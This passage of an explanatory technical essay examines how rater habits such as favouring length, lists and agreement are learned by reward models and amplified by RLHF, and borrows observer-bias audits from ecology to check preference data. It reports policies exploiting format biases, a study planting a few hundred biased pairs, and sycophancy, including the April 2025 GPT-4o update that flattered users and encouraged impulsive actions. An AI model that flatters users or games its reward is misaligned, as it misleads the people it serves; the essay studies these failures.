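The tired-rater example depends on whether raters choose longer answers, lists or confident answers more often late in a session than early in it, which apparently nobody has measured. Few datasets would allow anyone to measure it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the data usually don't record how long each person had been working, what breaks they took or what they had read before, and that it isn't always possible to tell which labels came from the same person. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar complaint about missing times and repeated items.

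The one published figure for fatigue in preference work is too weak to rely on. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, reports that the quality of choices between two answers fell by 0.08 per hour, but doesn't define the measure of quality. Only five people worked in that condition, and the figure doesn't show which answers benefited from the decline.

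Studies of other labelling jobs disagree about whether people's labelling drifts as they work. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in several batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, which suggests that people were labelling automatically, although the trend was weak for one of the three. Agreement among the three fell most steeply in the later batches.

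*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a 2026 study of rhetorical contrasts in research papers, found little sign that ratings drift steadily as annotators work. Its two annotators marked phrases as annoying or not, in random order. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat after the first fifth of the work. The other's varied more with the day than with the time spent working. For one group of phrases, it rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in a later batch labelled on a different day, but was flat within each batch.

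MultiPref contains more than 20,000 judgements of preference pairs. If its records preserve the order in which each person worked, they might give a first indication of whether raters choose the longer answer more often later in a session. About 4,400 judgements from the first half of people's sessions and as many from the second half would usually be enough to detect a 3-percentage-point rise, if raters saw the pairs in random order and their judgements were independent.

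## How reward models learn these habits and training enlarges them

A shift of a few percentage points in what raters choose can greatly change how a finished model behaves. The reward model learns to give slightly higher scores to responses with the trait raters favor, and training the policy on those scores can make it produce that trait almost every time.

### How a feature gains weight

The Bradley–Terry loss for one preference pair is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Suppose that a score is just a weighted sum of features, such as length and the number of list items. For each pair, training then changes the weight w of a feature by

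change in w = η (1 − σ(Δ)) d

where d is the amount of the feature in the chosen answer minus the amount in the rejected one, and η is a small step size. If chosen answers have more of the feature on average, its weight rises, whatever the raters' reasons were.

In the dataset where raters chose the longer answer in 650 of 1,000 pairs, d is 1 when the longer answer won and −1 when it lost, so its average is 0.30. At the start all scores are equal, so 1 − σ(Δ) is 0.5, and the weight on length rises by an average of 0.15η per pair. The rise slows as the predictions improve. If length is the only feature, the weight stops rising at 0.62, the score gap at which the model gives the longer answer a 65% chance of winning, matching the raters' choices.

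The weight that a reward model ends up giving to length also depends on its other features. If raters cared only about completeness, and the model could measure it perfectly, the weight on length would eventually fall back to zero. A real model measures completeness imperfectly, so length keeps some weight as a stand-in for it.

Simple features tend to gain weight early because a network already has strong internal signals for them. Suppose the signal for length is three times as large as the signal for sound reasoning, and both match the raters' choices equally often. The weight on length then changes three times as fast, and each unit of weight changes the score three times as much, so the effect of length on the score grows nine times as fast. The usual training algorithms even out the step sizes, which would cut the advantage to roughly threefold. Hermann and colleagues' experiments support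 the general argument, since their networks relied too heavily on easy features, but the experiments didn't test reward models.

The factor 1 − σ(Δ) scales each pair's influence on training. Once the weight on length has reached 0.62, this factor is 0.65 for a pair in which the shorter answer won and 0.35 for a pair in which the longer one won, so each exception now has more influence than a pair that fits the pattern. A model can reduce its loss on the exceptions by learning what made those short answers better or by memorising them.

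### What reward models memorised

Verhoeven and colleagues measured how much of this memorising happens. For both PRISM and Community Alignment, they trained the same reward model 25 times on overlapping subsets, with each pair appearing in 20 of them. Each subset included either all of a person's pairs or none, so a model couldn't learn that person's tastes from some pairs and apply them to others it hadn't trained on.

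Their measure of memorisation compares two averages:

memorisation = P(recorded choice | pair in training data) − P(recorded choice | pair left out)

If the models give the recorded choice a probability of 0.95 when trained on a pair and 0.40 when trained without it, the pair scores 0.55, and the models have mostly memorised it. If they give 0.90 when trained without it, the score is only 0.05, because other people's choices were enough to predict this one.

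To learn which pairs the models memorised, the researchers trained a small network to predict the memorisation scores from 84 features of each answer and what the datasets recorded about the people and systems involved. The network explained 39% of the variation in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment. Some of the remaining variation may be noise, since the second average in each score comes from only five models.

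In PRISM, where up to four of 21 systems replied to a person's first message, the best predictor was which system had written each answer. The reward models never saw the systems' names, so they must have recognised each system's style. They ranked the systems much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. When a person had preferred an answer from a generally unpopular system, the reward models did much worse if the pair of answers was new to them, but only moderately worse if they had trained on it. They had apparently learned which systems people usually liked and memorised the exceptions.

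This rule works well within PRISM because a system's usual quality is evidence about the quality of its next answer. It becomes a shortcut when a policy can score highly by copying a popular system's phrasing without matching its accuracy.

In Community Alignment, where all the answers came from one system, the models memorised choices by people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people joined in a second recruitment wave, added to include more people with less schooling. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference from other participants in their English or the topics they discussed, and concluded that the models were memorising a trace of how the data was collected. That may be right, but the recruitment wave and level of education overlap almost completely, so the data can't separate an effect of recruitment from a real difference in what these people wanted.

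By contrast, features related to length and complexity had about twice as much influence on the models' performance on unseen pairs as on pairs they had trained on. The models generally favoured the longer, more complex answer and memorised the cases in which a person had preferred something short. In PRISM, the chosen answers in the most heavily memorised pairs were brief, sometimes a single word. The models also favoured answers that did what the user asked, and had to memorise cases in which people preferred a refusal. Because a policy in training produces only new answers, these memorised exceptions don't apply, and the reward models score the answers by their general preferences for length and compliance.

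The models also memorised pairs in which people strongly preferred one response more than they memorised close calls, where memorising might have been more useful. In PRISM this was partly a result of the training loss, which took the strength of each preference into account, but the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss did not use preference strength.

Verhoeven and colleagues used small reward models, built on a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters. They deliberately trained them for three passes through the data, although one pass gave the best results on unseen pairs. Both choices affect how much the models memorise. In a smaller check, a 3-billion-parameter version gave scores that correlated strongly with those of the 1-billion-parameter version and ranked the features in the same order. The larger model memorised slightly more and was hardly any better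 on unseen pairs. The researchers don't extend their conclusions to models above 10 billion parameters, and they describe the results as associations, not causes.

### A few hundred biased pairs

A rare cue can affect a reward model. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and deleted every example containing bold type or lists. They then added a small number of pairs whose answers differed only in format, and always marked the formatted answer as the winner. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 counterfactual pairs for each format, where a model unaffected by format would choose the formatted version about half the time.

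| Biased pairs added | Bold version chosen | List version chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The researchers had at most 71,600 pairs before adding any, so 0.70% is no more than about 500.

The update rule explains why so few pairs were enough. In the cleaned data, neither answer ever contained bold type, so d was always zero and those pairs could not lower the weight on bold type. The added pairs differed only in format, so the model could reduce its loss on them only by rewarding format. Real raters' habits are mixed with other differences and with counterexamples, so a real habit would probably need more than 500 pairs to have the same effect. Rare cues do occur in ordinary data, though. In a collection of Chatbot Arena votes that Zhang and colleagues examined, 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of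 losing answers contained bold type.

Disagreement between raters can also favour format. Suppose half of them want a firm opinion and half want neutrality, but both halves slightly prefer lists. Over all the pairs, the average d is zero for firmness and positive for lists, so only lists gain weight. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report something similar from early work on a large preference dataset. When they mixed pairs with opposite preferences, reward models tended to learn spurious correlations such as pure text format. They give no numbers and say they didn't study this enough to include it in their main results, but it fits Wu's finding that swapping labels at random strengthened the link between length and score.

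### From a gap of 0.36 to 97% of answers

The policy's training maximises its average reward minus β times its drift from the starting policy. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the answers the new policy gives. Here π₀ is the starting policy and π the new one. The best possible policy under this objective is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

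where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training keeps the starting policy's probabilities but multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a short one and a long one, which are equally good and equally likely at the start. The long answer scores g points higher because of the raters' habit. If the policy gives the long answer with probability p, the objective is, apart from a constant,

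p g − β [p log(2p) + (1 − p) log(2(1 − p))]

At the maximum its slope is zero, so g = β log(p / (1 − p)), which gives

p = σ(g / β)

The tired-rater example produced a gap of 0.36. With β = 0.1, p is σ(3.6), so the policy gives the long answer about 97% of the time, although raters chose it only 59% of the time.

The raters' own share was σ(g), so β = 1 would reproduce it exactly, and any smaller β enlarges it:

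| Raters choose the long answer | Score gap | Policy, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.12 | 53% | 56% | 77% | 92% |
| 59% | 0.36 | 59% | 67% | 97% | 99.9% |

Developers want this enlargement when the preference is a good one. If raters pick the correct answer 80% of the time, the policy should give it more often than that. But the formula treats a real difference in quality and a rater's habit alike, so a developer can't strengthen one without the other just by choosing β.

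The example leaves out a good deal:

- The answers may not be equally likely at the start. If the starting policy gave the long answer 10% of the time, the trained one would give it 80% of the time. From 1%, it would reach 27%.
- They may not be equally good. If the short answer deserved 0.5 points more for quality, the net gap would be 0.14 in its favour, and the policy would give the long answer only 20% of the time.
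- Training may not reach the optimum. The formula assumes that the policy can represent any set of probabilities and that training continues until nothing improves. Real training usually stops earlier.
- The reward model may not fit the pair exactly. It fits many pairs at once, so the gap for any one of them may be larger or smaller than the raters' choices imply.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive a version that avoids the first two restrictions by comparing the policy trained on biased labels with the one unbiased labels would have produced. If the bias adds Δr to the score gap between two answers, it multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(Δr / β), however likely or good the two answers were. A bias that raises the rate at which raters choose the favoured answer from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the gap, and with β = 0.1 it multiplies the odds by about 3.3.

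By the same calculation with β = 0.1, the mild preference in Juzek and Ward's experiment, a gap of about 0.1, would raise the odds less than threefold, far less than the rise in "nuanced". Either the effective β was much smaller, or something other than this preference caused most of the rise.

### Policies trained on the biased scores

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether policies exploit a format bias. They first used best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This changes what users see without training the policy further. With a reward model biased towards bold type and lists, the share of selected answers containing bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n increased to 256, and the share containing lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

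These increases are modest. If the reward model had scored answers only on bold type, and each answer had independently had a 42.8% chance of containing it, the highest-scoring of eight answers would have contained bold type 99% of the time. The actual maximum would be lower because some prompts rarely lead to bold answers, but the reward model was evidently scoring other things too.

Training had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues started from a policy that rarely used bold type and tried three training methods with the same reward model, whose training data contained 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs. The first was direct preference training, which uses pairs of answers instead of scores. The reward model picked the best and worst of several answers to form each pair. The second method repeated this process for three rounds, each with new answers from the latest policy. The third was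 PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Direct preference training, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Direct preference training, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

All three methods used about the same number of prompts. The iterative policy was already about as biased as the one-round policy after the first of its three rounds, which used a third of the prompts. The later rounds added more bias because the policy kept producing new formatted answers for the reward model to favour. After each round, the researchers also made the resulting policy the new starting point for the penalty, so the penalty no longer counted earlier drift. In the formula, three rounds that each reach the optimum have the same effect as dividing β by three.

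This part of the experiment didn't include an unbiased reward model for comparison, so it can't show how much of the rise came from the planted pairs. For reference, Zhang and colleagues list another policy that started from the same model but learned from a reward model trained on more preference data and no planted pairs. That policy used bold type in 41.5% of its answers, so ordinary data can evidently have at least as strong an effect.

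The policies also seemed to improve. The three-round policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for length, rose from 10.2% to 33.1%. But some of that gain may come from formatting, because the test's judge, GPT-4, preferred the version with bold text in about nine out of ten pairs of otherwise identical answers, counting ties as half. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point to synthetic experiments that avoided this problem by using a larger reward model as the standard of quality. In those experiments, the score the policy was trained to raise kept rising after its score from the larger model had begun to fall.

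### When training increases agreement

With many possible answers, whether a behaviour becomes more common depends on how it goes with reward across all of them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked this out for agreement with a user's false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. For the best possible policy, the change in the share of agreeing answers is

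change = Cov(A, exp(r / β)) / Z = p (1 − p) (m₁ − m₀) / Z

The covariance is over the starting policy's answers to the prompt, p is the share of those answers that agree, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r / β) among agreeing and non-agreeing answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. When β is large, training changes the policy only slightly, and m₁ is larger if agreeing answers have the higher average score. If β is small, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, so a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can make m₁ larger even when agreeing answers score lower on average.

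Shapira and colleagues add that a starting policy that is confident of the facts is nearly immune, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. This holds for light training, but in the earlier example, a 1% share grew to 27% with a gap of 0.36 and β = 0.1.

They also show that training can make agreement less common even when raters prefer it in most comparisons. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters choose agreement. Suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, where the correction matters to everyone. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are slightly below zero because the strong preference for correction in the tenth comparison outweighs the mild preference for agreement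 in the other nine. Light training would therefore make agreement slightly less common.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions with added pressure from the user, such as a wrong suggestion. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, but a policy trained on these reward models would still learn to endorse many errors.

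The direction of the gap predicted the effect of best-of-n selection. As n grew, selection returned agreeing answers more often on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often on the other prompts. The researchers had measured the gap on answers from a different model, which makes this a fairer test of the prediction.

They suspect that the problem is worst when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because someone who writes a misconception into a prompt will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. The earlier results on this are mixed. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, but the people in Community Alignment, who also usually wrote their own prompts, did not.

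### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and in May it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which explained what had gone wrong.

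According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably increased the sycophancy because it can favour agreeable answers. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made it worse.

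The score gap in the formula can illustrate OpenAI's explanation, though the numbers here are invented and OpenAI hasn't published the real ones. If the main signal scores a correction 0.3 points above flattery, and the buttons score flattery 0.4 points above the correction, the result depends on how the developer weights the two signals. The correction leads by 0.09 when the main signal counts for 70% and the buttons for 30%, but flattery leads by 0.05 when the weights are equal. For two answers that start out equally likely, and β = 0.1, that change raises the share of flattering answers from 29% to 62%. OpenAI's explanation was an early assessment and didn't separate the effect of the buttons from that of the other changes.

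Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy specifically. The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem because, like the new reward signal, it relied on whether people liked the answers.

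## How ecologists find observer bias, and the same checks on preference data

Observer bias is the part of a pattern in species records that comes from who looked, where and how. Somebody has to walk past an orchid beside a road, notice it and write it down before it becomes a record. Ecologists call the chance that an observer records a species that is present the detection probability. If a wood holds N birds and an observer detects each one with probability p, the expected count is N × p. A count of 20 could therefore come from 25 birds and an observer with p = 0.8, or from 50 birds and an observer with p = 0.4. Similarly, a blank area on a map of orchid records may mean that no orchids grow there or that no botanist has looked.

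Preference labels also depend on what raters notice, and the raters in PreferRead skipped more words towards the end of an answer. Botanists decide where to go, whereas companies usually assign pairs to their raters, but preference datasets still have gaps. If both answers in every pair were the same length, nobody could learn from the choices whether people prefer longer answers. Movva and colleagues allow for this by describing both the preferences a dataset can measure and the ones its raters express.

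### Counting each person's share

*Widespread sampling biases in herbaria revealed from large-scale digitization* (Daru, Park and colleagues, 2017) examined about 4.6 million pressed plants from Australia, South Africa and New England for five kinds of bias. Each kind suggests something to count in preference data.

| Kind of bias | Finding in all three regions | What to count in preference data |
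|---|---|---|
| Spatial | More than half the specimens came from within 2 km of a road | Pairs for each topic and language |
| Temporal | People collected mostly in spring and summer | Labels for each hour, weekday and session |
| Trait | Threatened species had fewer specimens each | Length and format of chosen and rejected answers |
| Phylogenetic | Closely related species had similar numbers of specimens | Wins for each family of models |
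| Collector | A few people supplied half the specimens or more | Labels for each rater, and how often that rater chose the longer answer |

To test whether plants were collected more often near roads, Daru and colleagues placed as many random points in each region as there were specimens, repeated this a thousand times, and measured how far the points were from a road. The real specimens came from much closer to roads. This comparison works because calculating the distance from a random point to a road requires no knowledge of plants.

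Other biases have no such baseline. In Australia, 81% of specimens were collected below 500 metres, but Daru and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect where the plants grow. They can't easily check, because much of what botanists know about plant abundance comes from the same specimens. Length bias in preference data is hard to check for a similar reason, since there is usually no independent count of how often the longer answer was better.

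In Australia, 2% of collectors supplied at least half the specimens. The figure was 3.2% in New England and 9.5% in South Africa. One Australian, A. C. Beauglehole, supplied 46,728 specimens. Daru and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the habits of such people shaped whole collections, for instance if someone collected mainly near a holiday home.

Writers of training examples can be just as unevenly productive, as the splits by writer in CommonsenseQA showed. Counting each rater's labels could likewise change how we interpret the 650 longer answers chosen in 1,000 pairs. Suppose 20 people did the rating. Three supplied 500 of the labels and chose the longer answer 80% of the time, while the other 17 supplied the rest and chose it half the time. Together they chose the longer answer 400 + 250 = 650 times. The total would also be 650 if each of the 20 people chose the longer answer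 65% of the time. Averaging the rates over people instead of labels distinguishes the two cases, giving 54.5% in the first and 65% in the second.

Individual rates are noisy, however. With 41 pairs each, the average in PRISM, a rater with no leaning either way will often land anywhere between 35% and 65%. (The real margin is wider, because PRISM's pairs come from scores that a person gave to several answers at once.) With 178 pairs, the average in the Community Alignment data mentioned earlier, the range is about 43% to 57%. An auditor should therefore ask whether the rates vary more than chance would make them:

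variance of true rates ≈ variance of observed rates − average of r(1 − r) / n

Here r is a rater's rate and n is the number of pairs that person judged. If the observed rates have a standard deviation of 10 points and everyone judged 41 pairs, chance accounts for about 7.8 points. Subtracting the variances (not the standard deviations) leaves a real spread of about 6.2 points. In most datasets of this size, it would be a mistake to single out the rater with the highest rate as biased.

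Comparing raters also assumes that they saw similar pairs. This is reasonable if a company assigned the pairs at random, but it fails if people wrote their own prompts. Someone who asks for travel plans may have better reasons to choose long answers than someone who asks for synonyms.

In *The collector practices that shape spatial, temporal, and taxonomic bias in herbaria*, Schmidt, Saban and colleagues conclude that habits common to most collectors shaped the overall bias more than the quirks of individuals, which is a reason not to expect too much from looking for dominant people. Their data from the northeastern United States were even more lopsided than Daru and colleagues', with 57 of 9,247 collectors supplying half of nearly a million specimens. But about 90% of the specimens dated from May to September, and even the less prolific collectors worked mostly in those months. The most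 prolific did have some habits of their own, such as collecting almost exclusively from June to August and returning to the same places. Giving them less weight would reduce some of the geographic bias, but the data would still include very few winter specimens.

If all 20 raters choose the longer answer 65% of the time, the audit will likewise find no rater who stands out. That result rules out a few raters as the cause of the pattern, but it can't show whether the raters share a habit or a correct judgement.

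Inconsistent names also make it hard to tell who collected what. Schmidt and colleagues found that "Mrs. C. S. Phelps" had collected under several other versions of her name, and they discarded 233,321 records because the collector's name was too ambiguous. A data supplier that gives its workers a new number for each project creates the same problem, because one very productive rater will look like several ordinary ones.

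### When a new person starts counting

Volunteers for the North American Breeding Bird Survey have counted birds along more than 3,000 fixed routes since 1966. Once a year, one observer drives each 39.4-kilometre route, makes 50 stops and counts every bird seen or heard in three minutes at each stop. Ecologists use the counts to estimate whether each species is increasing or declining. But volunteers retire, and their replacements may hear better or know more songs. Of 2,293 routes with more than five years of data, only 367 had the same observer throughout.

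Sauer, Peterjohn and Link (1994), in *Observer Differences in the North American Breeding Bird Survey*, tested whether differences between observers affected the counts. On each route, they randomly picked one change in the count between surveys by the same observer and one between surveys by different observers, then checked which was larger. If observers were interchangeable, each kind of change should be larger about equally often. Changes tended to be larger with a new observer for 84.6% of the 369 species, and the difference was statistically significant for 49.6%, when chance alone would give about 5%. Gaps between surveys were longer when observers changed, which also gave populations more time to change, but leaving out gaps of more than a year lowered the share of species with a significant difference only to 44.3%.

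Differences between observers would do little harm to a trend if they were random. Sauer and colleagues found that newer observers tended to count more birds than their predecessors. Imagine that one person counts 20 robins every year for ten years and a successor counts 25 every year for the next ten. A line through all 20 counts slopes upward although neither person saw any increase. To prevent this, they fitted a line for each route in which every observer has a separate starting level:

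ln(count + 0.5) = b × year + aᵢ

The slope b is the trend shared by all observers on the route, and aᵢ is the level for observer i. (Adding 0.5 avoids taking the logarithm of zero.) In the example, the two observers have different levels, and the slope is zero. Of 409 species, 66.7% appeared to be increasing when observers were left out of the analysis and 52.1% when they were included.

The survey's quality control may have contributed to the upward drift. Coordinators could compare a newcomer's counts with those of earlier observers on the route, and Sauer and colleagues suspect that the coordinators questioned low counts but readily accepted high ones. A company that checks new raters' verdicts against those of established raters could also cause drift, by keeping the newcomers who share the established raters' habits.

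The equivalent model for preference data gives each rater a leaning:

log-odds that rater j chooses the longer answer in pair i = qᵢ + aⱼ

where qᵢ is the appeal of the longer answer in that pair to a typical rater, and aⱼ is how much more or less than others rater j favours length. Thomas and colleagues used the same idea at Bing when they gave each judge a personal baseline. The model needs pairs that several people judged, or at least pairs assigned at random, since otherwise it can't tell a rater who likes long answers from one whose long answers happened to be good. With four judgements per pair, as in MultiPref, a simpler version is to compare each person's choices with those of the other three on the same pairs.

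Movva and colleagues fitted a similar model to the Community Alignment dataset, with separate weights for each rater on features that are a matter of taste. These weights improved predictions of what people chose, so at least some of the differences between raters in that dataset are stable enough to measure.

The method is less powerful for preference data than for bird surveys, though. Adding 0.5 to every rater's leaning and subtracting 0.5 from every qᵢ leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the model can only estimate each rater's leaning relative to the others. Bird surveys have the same limitation, but it hardly matters for trends. An observer who always misses half the robins will still record a 10% decline as a 10% decline, because the missing half cancels out when one year's count is divided by another's. Sauer and colleagues point out that once an analysis allows for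 observers, their consistency over time matters more than whether they agree with one another. A reward model has no earlier year to divide by, so it learns the overall preference for length, including whatever part all the raters share. Consistency doesn't remove this bias, since a rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent.

### Beginners and veterans

A fixed level for each observer also misses changes in how one person counts over time. Kendall, Peterjohn and Sauer suspected that people count better after their first year on a route, which would make populations seem to grow (*First-time observer effects in the North American Breeding Bird Survey*, 1996). They removed the counts from every observer's first year on each route and estimated the trends again. The estimated trend fell for 415 of 459 species, by 1.8 percentage points a year on average.

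That result comes from an analysis that weights all routes equally. Under the survey's usual method, which gives more weight to routes with more precise data, the trend fell for 275 of 416 species, and the differences were generally small. The effect of beginners therefore seems common, but it made little difference to the estimates people used.

Long service can have the opposite effect. In *Observer aging and long-term avian survey data quality*, Farmer, Leonard and colleagues (2014) used a separate survey, the Atlas of the Breeding Birds of Ontario, to compare observers over 50 with observers under 40. The older group was significantly less likely to detect 13 of 43 species. Among nine high-pitched species, the gap was larger for higher-pitched songs, as expected from hearing loss. But detection also declined at other pitches, so hearing is probably not the only cause.

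Farmer and colleagues then turned to the Breeding Bird Survey, where each observer keeps one identification number for life. They didn't know the observers' ages, so they used the years since each person's first survey. Detection declined as years of service increased in four of six groups of species, and those four groups contained 59 of the 64 species tested. To avoid mistaking a real fall in bird numbers for an effect of ageing, they compared observers with others in the same region and required at least three observers per region. At the time, the official analysis accounted for an observer's first year but not for ageing.

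The same check for raters is to leave out each person's first session and see whether the preference for longer answers changes. If it drops, beginners probably relied on length while they were learning the guidelines. A later rise would fit fatigue or boredom, so it makes sense to plot the rate across all of a person's sessions, not just the early ones. Pairs often change during a project, for example because a newer model writes the answers. An analyst can allow for this by adapting Farmer and colleagues' regional comparison to compare beginners with experienced raters who worked on the same batch.

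Leaving out first sessions can also change who is in the dataset. In Schmidt and colleagues' data, 70% of collectors gathered fewer than ten specimens each and supplied only 1.5% of the total. If raters are similarly uneven, leaving out first sessions could remove most of the raters but few of the labels, and the remaining data would reflect the preferences of frequent raters. A fair test compares first and later sessions from the same raters.

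### Cues nobody has named

All of these checks work only for features the analyst has thought of in advance, such as length. Botanists can't list every reason for picking one plant over another either, so Schmidt and colleagues used the collection records to find which plants people favoured. They plotted the number of specimens of each species against the number of people who had collected it, and fitted a curve. The pink lady's slipper, a showy orchid, had 444 collectors, well above the number the curve predicted, while hairy panicgrass had 153, well below it.

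Schmidt and colleagues looked for what the neglected plants had in common only after listing them. Many were grasses, sedges, willows and peat mosses, which are hard to tell apart without a microscope or a specimen at the right stage of growth. The researchers suggest that people avoid collecting plants they can't identify. This is still a hypothesis, but the list of neglected plants didn't depend on it.

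*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this kind of search for text. A language model is given small batches of unlabeled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. One line might check whether an answer has more than 300 words. A second language model checks the code, and the program then merges near-duplicates, runs each remaining line over the whole dataset, and tests whether the result is associated with the label. With hundreds of candidates, some will match the label by chance, so the method corrects for the number of tests and keeps a pattern only if the association reappears in a held-back 30% of the data.

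For classifiers, a language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right label, and the researchers check whether the classifier's prediction changes. On MultiNLI, where the search had rediscovered known cues such as negation and word overlap, one classifier relied on nine of ten patterns and another on six. On film reviews, words like "terrible" and "superb" were strongly associated with the label, but removing them while preserving the sentiment barely affected the predictions. As with Srikanth and Rudinger's edited SNLI pairs, models didn't necessarily rely on the cues in their data.

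Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench 2, but not the second stage. The table shows some of the patterns they found. The figures for answers without a pattern follow from the odds ratios they report.

| Part of the benchmark | Pattern in the answer | Chosen with it | Chosen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus (keeping to the question) | More than 300 words | 18% | 58% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | 19% | 59% |
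| Safety | An apology | 89% | 24% |
| Mathematics | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | 86% | 21% |
| Factuality | Section headings | 47% | 24% |
| Ties (several correct answers) | Much longer than the prompt | 16% | 28% |

In a sixth part, on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the tests. That part may have no surface cue, or it may have one that a line of code can't express.

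Ravuru and Srivastava are only partly right that the search recovered known biases of reward models. The headings in the factuality questions fit the preference for formatting that Zhang and colleagues found. But in the focus questions, length and lists mark the rejected answer, so a reward model that simply gave long answers lower scores would do well on them. And because Ravuru and Srivastava tested no reward model, their results describe the benchmark, not what any model relies on.

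Not every pattern in the table is spurious. When someone asks for a stranger's personal details, a polite refusal, including the apology, may well be the right answer. The opening phrase in answers to the mathematics questions is more suspicious, because it has no bearing on whether the solution is correct. It may be a mannerism of a model that often got the answers right. After the search has finished, people still have to judge which patterns are spurious.

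The search also misses anything code can't test, such as a condescending tone or a vague argument. Movva and colleagues' method can pick up some of these. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes each text using a few features from a large set, and then puts the useful features into words. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of that work, reports that five to ten such features account for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. If so, an auditor could read the whole list. But the verbal description of a feature may be slightly wrong, whereas a line of code gives the same result every time.

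With code, an analyst could also run each line on one rater's choices at a time to see whether an association comes from a few people or from nearly everyone, though Ravuru and Srivastava didn't do this. Schmidt and colleagues made a similar check by counting the collectors for each species.

### What a dataset has to record

A search for unnamed cues needs only the answers and the labels, so it works on almost any preference dataset. The other checks need more:

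- Counting labels per person requires an identifier that stays the same across projects. It can be a number, as in the Breeding Bird Survey, so it needn't reveal a name.
- Separating raters' leanings from the quality of the answers requires pairs that several people judged, or a record that the assignment was random.
- Leaving out first sessions requires the time of each judgement, or at least the order in which each person worked.

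Of the public datasets covered here, MultiPref comes closest to supporting these checks. Its records identify each crowdworker and include their level of expertise and the reasons for their choices, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. It is the best of these datasets for estimating raters' leanings because several people judged every pair. Its response times can't identify a rater's first session without dates or the order of work.

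PRISM and Community Alignment also let analysts group choices by person, as Verhoeven and colleagues did when they kept each person's pairs together. Both datasets can be used to count labels and to compare the average person with the average label. But participants in PRISM wrote their own prompts, and so did most of those in Community Alignment, so differences between raters will partly reflect what they asked about. An analyst could reduce this effect by comparing people only on shared prompts or within the same topic, but would then have fewer pairs for each person.

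A developer who is still collecting data can get most of this with little extra work. Sending one pair in ten to three raters instead of one increases the number of labels by 20%, and storing a worker number and a time with each label takes almost no effort. Adding these details later is much harder. Farmer and colleagues had to estimate the ages of Ontario's birdwatchers from public sources such as naturalists' newsletters, and could do so for 626 of 1,230 people.

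## Modelling the bias and holding it at one level

An ecologist who knows that botanists rarely stray far from roads can measure how far each place is from a road and include that distance in the model as a bias covariate, a measured variable that tracks the bias. Once the model has estimated how the number of records changes with distance, the ecologist can use it to draw a map as if every place were equally far from a road. Developers do much the same with answer length when they rank language models, and some also do it inside reward models.

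### A map with every place beside a road

Warton, Renner and Ramp (2013), in *Model-Based Control of Observer Bias for the Analysis of Presence-Only Data*, used records of trees and shrubs from the Blue Mountains region near Sydney. Park rangers had been reporting one of the trees, *Eucalyptus apiculata*, since 1972 wherever they happened to see it, but nobody had noted where they looked and found none. The reports tended to come from near main roads.

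The first step is to fit the reports to the environment and the bias covariates together:

ln λ(s) = f(x(s)) + g(z(s))

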